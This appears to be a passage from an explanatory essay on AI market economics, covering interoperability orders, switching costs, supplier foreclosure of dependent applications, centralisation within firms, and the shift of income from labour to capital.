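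The EU order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free access to a service that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The investigation was still open. ChatGPT can do without WhatsApp, so the order probably matters more for companies like Luzia, which have no popular app of their own.

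### What it costs to switch

ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025. A user who switches to a new assistant would have to explain her job, her family and how she likes her letters written all over again. If this took three hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, switching would cost her $60, and a rival worth $5 a month more to her would need a year to make up for it. If she could copy her old assistant's notes in 15 minutes, switching would cost $5, which she would recover in a month. Anthropic already offers a way to import such notes into Claude.

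Companies have more to move when they change AI suppliers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* explains that a firm that fine-tunes a closed model usually does so on the supplier's machines and never receives the adapted model. The legal assistant CoCounsel, for example, used about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers had refined over six months. A firm in this position that changes supplier keeps its questions but has to pay for the fine-tuning and testing again.

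Connecting assistants to company databases used to be another obstacle. Anthropic published a common standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A company can now build one connection and use it with several assistants. However, the OECD expects security concerns about agents with deep access to company systems to favour large suppliers that can sell the assistant and the security software together.

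Developers who reach many models through one connection switch easily. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied one service that offers this, OpenRouter, in early 2025 and found that new models gained most of their users within a few weeks. Four popular applications each used a mix of models. But in the two coding applications, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model, even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on a coding test and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. So easy switching doesn't remove all of a seller's pricing power. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had only just come out, and Fradkin's data don't cover people who use ChatGPT directly.

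### Do assistants have network effects?

In the earlier Windows example, developers ignored a system with 3 million users because adapting a program to it cost $1 million and would have brought in only $600,000. With a common standard, adapting a service to another assistant might cost $20,000. At the same sales per user, an assistant with 100,000 users would cover that cost. Assistants can also use ordinary websites without modification.

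Data can also create a network effect, since people may prefer the product they expect other users' data to improve. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright think such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. People can also keep two assistants on the same phone, while using two operating systems was much less practical.

A stronger network effect could develop if assistants begin to choose shops and services for people. Sellers would work hardest to appear in the assistant with the most users, and the better selection of sellers would attract more users. The assistant's owner could also steer people towards its own services. *The Inference Bottleneck* predicts that owners will do this more when those services are very profitable and users don't notice the steering.

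### When a supplier competes with its customers

A model maker that also sells applications can slow the service it provides to rivals, as in the earlier example from Gaston Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck*. Economists call this foreclosure, and the paper identifies when it is profitable.

The model has one supplier and several identical rivals. The supplier first chooses a price for access and the quality of service for itself and for the others. Rivals then decide whether to enter, and customers choose among the applications by quality and price. The supplier favours its own application if

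α × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model.
- m is the supplier's profit per customer on its own application, s is that application's market share, and r is each rival's share.
- p is what a rival pays for access, and ρ is the probability that it enters the market.
- η is the percentage by which that probability falls when service gets 1% worse, and q is the quality of service rivals receive.

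The left side is what the supplier gains by slightly improving its own service and worsening its rivals', and the right side is the access revenue it loses when rivals leave. If worsening rivals' service moves 10,000 customers who pay $20 a month to the supplier's application, the supplier gains $200,000 a month before running costs. This is worth doing if one rival that pays $150,000 a month for access leaves, but not if two do.

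In the model, rivals pay a flat fee for access. Real suppliers mostly charge by the token, which weakens their motive to take a rival's customers. If a rival passes on $12 of each customer's $20 to the supplier, the supplier gains only $8 by taking that customer, or $80,000 for all 10,000. Losing even one rival's payments would cost the supplier more than that.

The assumption of a single supplier matters more. With several good suppliers, a rival can leave without closing down, so η is higher and the supplier loses more by providing bad service. Besanson acknowledges this and expects foreclosure mainly where an application relies on features of one model. A supplier could also treat developers well until they depend on it, then worsen its service. If an application would earn $1 million a year with another supplier but switching costs $300,000, its current supplier can worsen service until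 the application earns only $700,000 that year.

The paper also estimates how strongly companies would favour their own applications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These numbers don't follow from its formula. With the paper's own values for Google, the formula gives at most about 0.08, even if Google had no access revenue to lose. The estimates are better read as Besanson's judgement about which companies have the strongest motive.

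In at least one clear case, a supplier has cut off an application that depended on it. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of compute. Windsurf got its access back in July, after a different company bought it.

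Other cases are ambiguous. Developers complained in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of shifting computing power to newer models. The company denied doing this deliberately, and Besanson doesn't treat the complaints as evidence of foreclosure. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about a dozen partners, citing the model's hacking ability. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can now apply for access to the latest version.

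A company that buys AI models from a competitor can become less dependent on it by training its own. Cursor's suppliers include Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor. In 2026, Cursor trained its own coding model, starting from an open-weight model by Moonshot.

### Which remedy fits which barrier

| Barrier | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive default deals | Ban on exclusivity | Paid defaults that people never change |
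| A phone or messaging service closed to rival assistants | Interoperability: rivals get the same technical access | The owner's assistant may still appear first |
| An assistant's memory of its user | Data portability | Habit |
| Connections to company systems | Common standards | The cost of testing a new model |
| Bundling | A cheaper plan without the assistant | The convenience of a built-in product |
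| A leader's data from use | Compulsory data sharing | Differences in compute and skill |
| Worse service for dependent applications | Equal treatment, checked by audits | Discrimination too small to detect |

Existing portability rights may not cover everything an assistant stores about a user. European privacy law lets people move data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions a company has drawn from that data. A user could take her old messages to a new assistant, but perhaps not the profile the old assistant built from them.

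Requiring a market leader to share its data can also hurt customers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer with a good product may charge very little at first to attract customers and collect their data. If it expects the law to give it the leader's data next year, it has less reason to charge so little, and the leader no longer has to match its low price. Sharing still helps customers in the model if the newcomer would not have cut its price much without it.

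Besanson proposes that auditors send identical requests through a supplier's own application and through the access it sells, then compare speed and error counts. Small differences may have innocent causes, such as search tools or stored instructions that the supplier's application adds. He argues that perfect equality would discourage investment and suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 on his scale, though he doesn't derive that range from the model.

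## Who gains among users: small firms, large firms, workers and owners

An independent café and a chain with thousands of branches can subscribe to the same AI model at the same price. Even if this continues, and no model maker is powerful enough to favour either of them, the two businesses may benefit very differently from the model, and within each the owner may gain more or less than the staff.

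### Why cheap cognition could favour headquarters

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because much of the knowledge they need is held by people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows her customers' habits but can't write down everything she knows and send it to a ministry. The same reasoning helps explain why large firms leave many decisions to local managers.

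*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this reason by turning local know-how into something headquarters can own and copy, and by letting headquarters process far more information.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the income, and someone who could earn more without the others gets a larger share. People try harder when they expect to keep more of the income, so ownership affects how much the business earns.

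The answer depends on two numbers:

- The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when she and headquarters control both cafés instead of only hers.
- Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of that effort's value she could still get from her own café without headquarters. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Central ownership is better if

λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Suppose a manager's extra effort would add $600 to what she and headquarters could earn from her café, and $120 to what she could earn from it alone. If she owns the café, the model's bargaining rule gives her a sixth of the $600 and half of the $120, or $160. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but she gets a sixth of a larger sum, λ × $600. That is $160 if λ is 1.6 and $200 if λ is 2. (She also gets a share of what her effort adds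 when all three work together, which is the same in both cases.)

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold everyone tries harder under central ownership, which makes it the better arrangement. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge, her café is worth nothing to headquarters without her, so owning both cafés brings no gain from coordination. In that case, the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as the world Hayek described, and think AI is ending it by learning from sales records, transcripts and the work of experienced staff.

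Headquarters also needs the capacity to use all this information. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, central ownership is better if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. If coordination makes a manager's effort 50% more valuable, raising capacity from five cafés to ten is enough to satisfy the condition. The formula treats the managers as identical, and nobody has measured λ or α for real firms, so it explains how AI could favour headquarters but not how often it will.

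Ordinary computers have already had this effect in some companies. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

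### What headquarters could lose

In a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that headquarters has know-how too. In a franchise, the local work often follows a manual, while the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing a supply chain, belong to headquarters. If AI makes these skills portable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

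Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their reasoning can lead to this conclusion, though they think headquarters will keep its advantage where the branches depend heavily on one another. The two papers therefore differ partly on whether headquarters' knowledge or local knowledge will become easier to share. In many businesses both probably will, leaving size itself as the remaining advantage. An independent café can use a model to learn how a chain negotiates with its coffee supplier, but it still won't have the chain's order volume.

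Goldfarb expects AI to give individuals the abilities of large organisations. This depends on AI spreading widely, which he thinks will happen fast. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Businesses can also coordinate without common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, offer small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis, and the sellers still make their own business decisions. But a seller on Amazon depends on Amazon for customers, much as self-published authors did, so her freedom to make decisions may not give her as much bargaining power.

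Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept several other limits:

- AI does worse on rare cases with little data, and people may still read a customer's face or voice better.
- A distant controller can react too slowly. A signal to Mars and back takes at least four minutes, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself.
- Laws may require a human decision, and people may insist on a human judge or therapist even when the law doesn't.
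- Local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when conditions change quickly.

They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. They don't claim that centralisation will increase steadily, or that the transition will be short.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a way AI may amplify concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Both can be right. Suppose such a company takes the business of a corporation that paid 2,000 people $100,000 each. Power spreads among firms because a newcomer has beaten a large one, but the $200 million a year that used to go to employees now goes to the founder, the suppliers or the customers.

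### Assistants and agents help different people

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) examine how AI affects people with different levels of knowledge. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and take problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. A junior lawyer, for instance, drafts contracts and asks a partner about unusual clauses, which saves the partner's limited time for hard problems.

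AI can enter this arrangement as an assistant that only gives advice, or as an autonomous agent that also does the work. An assistant helps the juniors most, because they can solve more problems without a partner and it doesn't compete with them for the drafting.

An autonomous AI that is only as good as a junior hurts juniors. It competes with them for drafting work, and the best partners can now earn more by supervising the AI than by helping people. The remaining juniors have to rely on less knowledgeable advisers. If the AI is as good as a partner, however, the least knowledgeable people gain again because they can get expert help cheaply. Some former advisers then have to return to routine work.

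| Kind of AI | Least knowledgeable people | Most knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | Gain the most | Do worse than with autonomous AI |
| Autonomous, as good as a routine worker | Lose | Gain |
| Autonomous, as good as an adviser | Gain | Gain |

Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only assist. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore help the least knowledgeable people but reduce total output.

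Every firm in the model can use the same AI, so these results don't depend on anyone having market power. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, which may not hold during a chip shortage. They also assume that the AI's level of knowledge is fixed. If it matched the most capable people at everything, knowing more than other people would no longer raise anyone's pay. Ide and Talamàs cite an earlier textbook model in which such machines eliminate inequality in labour income. People would still differ in what they own.

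The distinction helps explain why early studies found that AI mostly helped beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service workers who received suggested replies from an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers and little change among the most experienced. That assistant could not handle a case by itself, so its effects are a poor guide to those of autonomous agents, which now use most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

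### What the evidence shows about firms

Goldfarb's best evidence that AI empowers individuals is a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 776 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it.

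The result shows that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes, but not that a lone inventor can compete with Procter & Gamble (P&G). Everyone in the experiment worked for P&G, which has the factories and brands needed to turn an idea into a product. P&G could use AI to develop more products with the same staff, or the same number with fewer people. The experiment used a much weaker model than those available in late 2026.

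Large firms were the first to adopt AI. In a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms covering 2017, fewer than 6% used any of the AI-related technologies it asked about, but most of the very largest firms did. AI use has since become much more common. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of American firms use it. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't give an exact rate of growth.

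Firms now differ more in how much they spend on AI than in whether they use it. In March 2026, executives told Barrero and colleagues that they expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee that year, up from $1,358 in 2025. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, less than the $240 annual cost of a $20-a-month subscription. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Spending was highest in larger firms and in knowledge-intensive industries such as professional services.

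Small firms spend much less on AI per employee than large firms do, which suggests that AI is worth more to firms with the data, staff and processes to use it intensively. If AI simply replaced expertise that small firms couldn't afford, they would have little reason to spend so much less. Still, higher spending doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. A plumber who uses a cheap assistant to write quotes may gain as much per dollar as a bank that is rebuilding its software.

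Studies of firms' growth also suggest that large firms gain more, though most of their data are old. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment in the decade before ChatGPT by using résumés and job advertisements to count employees with AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products. Most of the growth was in firms that were already large, and their industries became more concentrated.

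At that time, a firm usually had to hire specialists to use AI, but a small firm can now rent a model. The same measure would miss a two-person company that depends on AI every day but employs no AI specialist. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that different datasets can lead to different conclusions because they differ in whether they record who invents AI or who uses it, and whether they capture work inside the firm or what it buys from outside.

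*Canaries in the Gold Mine*, a newer paper by Babina and colleagues, extends into the period of current AI and finds that firms investing more in AI gained roughly one additional percentage point of productivity growth a year (reported in Long 2026, *Fact of the Week*). According to a University of Maryland summary, these gains occurred in 2018–2024, built up over several years, and came mainly from knowledge embedded in a firm's own systems, data and workflows. This gives established firms an advantage that a newcomer with the same model can't copy quickly. But the study covers public companies and again measures AI investment by counting AI-skilled employees, so it can't show how small private firms have done.

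Large firms' share of corporate assets was also rising long before AI. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found in about a century of American tax records that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by the 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster. This suggests that economies of scale became stronger, though it doesn't prove that technology strengthened them.

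Retailing fits the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of American sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But national figures can overstate how much shoppers' choices narrowed. If a chain opens a branch in a town with one local shop, retailing becomes more concentrated nationally but less concentrated in that town.

The recent rise in new-business applications is weak evidence for Goldfarb's view. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. The number had already reached about 5.4 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain most of the increase. Many applicants also never hire anyone. A rise in young firms' share of sales in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence.

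### If capital can replace labour

Workers can lose power to owners even if small firms do well and every AI market is competitive. Suppose handling an insurance claim takes $80 of staff time and $20 of buildings and equipment. With AI it takes $5 of staff time and $35 of machines, energy and other capital. Competition among AI sellers and among insurers cuts the price from $100 to $40, so customers receive the whole saving. But wages fall from 80% of the cost to 12.5%. Competition eliminates monopoly profit, but investors still earn an ordinary return on the machines.

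The displaced clerks may find other jobs, since customers can spend the $60 they save on something else. That spending raises demand for labour if people make the other product, but if machines can make it too, most of the money goes to capital again. The case for lasting harm to workers therefore depends on AI being able to replace labour nearly everywhere.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect companies to first stop hiring junior office workers, then dismiss staff at higher and higher levels. Most people have power mainly because someone needs their work, so they would lose that power along with their jobs.

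Owners would gain power at the same time, because money would buy results more reliably. An investor today has to find talented people, judge their ability and persuade them to take the job, often by giving them part of the company. If AI could replace those people, the investor could cheaply rent as many copies of an AI that is an excellent researcher as the available machines could run. Everyone could rent the same AI, but people with more money could rent more copies and give them better laboratories.

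Drago and Laine compare the result to countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments have less reason to educate people, because that revenue doesn't come from people's work. Later in the essay, they assume that a few companies and states will control AI, but the argument about owners and workers doesn't depend on that assumption.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes a more precise version of the argument. Until now, production has needed both capital and labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulated more capital, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable. If robots and AI could use the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer reduce its returns or make workers more valuable in this way.

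Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital has not been easy to substitute for labour in the United States. They expect AI to change this.

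A larger capital share increases inequality because people own such different amounts of capital. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Shares in public companies are especially concentrated:

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

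Suppose national income doubles from $100 to $200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages stay at $60, and capital income rises from $40 to $140. If the extra $100 goes to people in proportion to the stock they own, the richest 1% get $54 and the poorest half get $1. This can happen without anyone's wages falling, and Trammell and Patel say wages could even be very high in their scenario.

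The real distribution could be even less equal. Many AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily buy their shares. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and AI is unlikely to make a modest house much more productive.

### Replies to the ownership argument

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts Trammell and Patel's prediction that the share will approach 100%. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow without limit. In the earlier example with σ at 2, capital's share is only about 87% after capital per worker has grown a hundredfold.

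Albrecht also thinks obsolescence may stop capital from growing that far. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, it must earn 33% of its price a year to be worth buying. Once there are so many machines that another one would earn less, investment only replaces the old ones. But machines become obsolete fastest when new ones are improving quickly. The same savings then buy more computing power each year, so effective capital can keep growing.

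The first objection is stronger, but much of the argument about power holds even if it is right. Albrecht thinks capital's share could reach 70%, and a fall in labour's share from 60% to 30% would be an enormous change.

Another reply is that people will find new work. *Stratechery*'s Ben Thompson, as summarised by Slashdot, points out that people found other valuable things to do when farming stopped employing most of them. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive in a world where AI did everything. The farming example is less reassuring for a technology that can also learn the new jobs, unless customers specifically want a person to do them.

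Ownership can also change. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, so Norwegians benefit from capital that few of them could have bought. Drago and Laine admit that oil wealth doesn't always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. But Norway had a stable democracy and an effective civil service before it found oil.

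Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage work that mattered to the economy. They propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that investors can't avoid it by moving. Albrecht replies that investors can also avoid it by saving less. If they insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means investments must earn 10% before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, and wages fall as long as people still work alongside those machines. The government could use the revenue to compensate workers, but they would already be bearing part of the tax through lower wages. Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives.

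### Labour's share of income in 2026

Workers received 52.7% of output in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits in the same quarter were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output, and that 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The percentages differ partly because gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government and housing.

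These figures don't show that AI is responsible. Labour's share had already fallen by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. The executives in Barrero and colleagues' survey had seen little effect on employment by early 2026, and expected AI to reduce their workforces by only 1.2% over three years. Their forecasts covered their own firms, so they leave out any jobs that new companies create.

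Part of the earlier decline in labour's share of income came from the growth of large firms. David Autor and colleagues found that between 1982 and 2012, sales in many American industries shifted towards very productive companies that paid out a smaller share of their income in wages. Labour's share fell mainly because of this shift, and changed much less within the typical firm. If AI helps such companies take customers from smaller competitors, labour's share could fall further even if no company replaces its own workers with machines.
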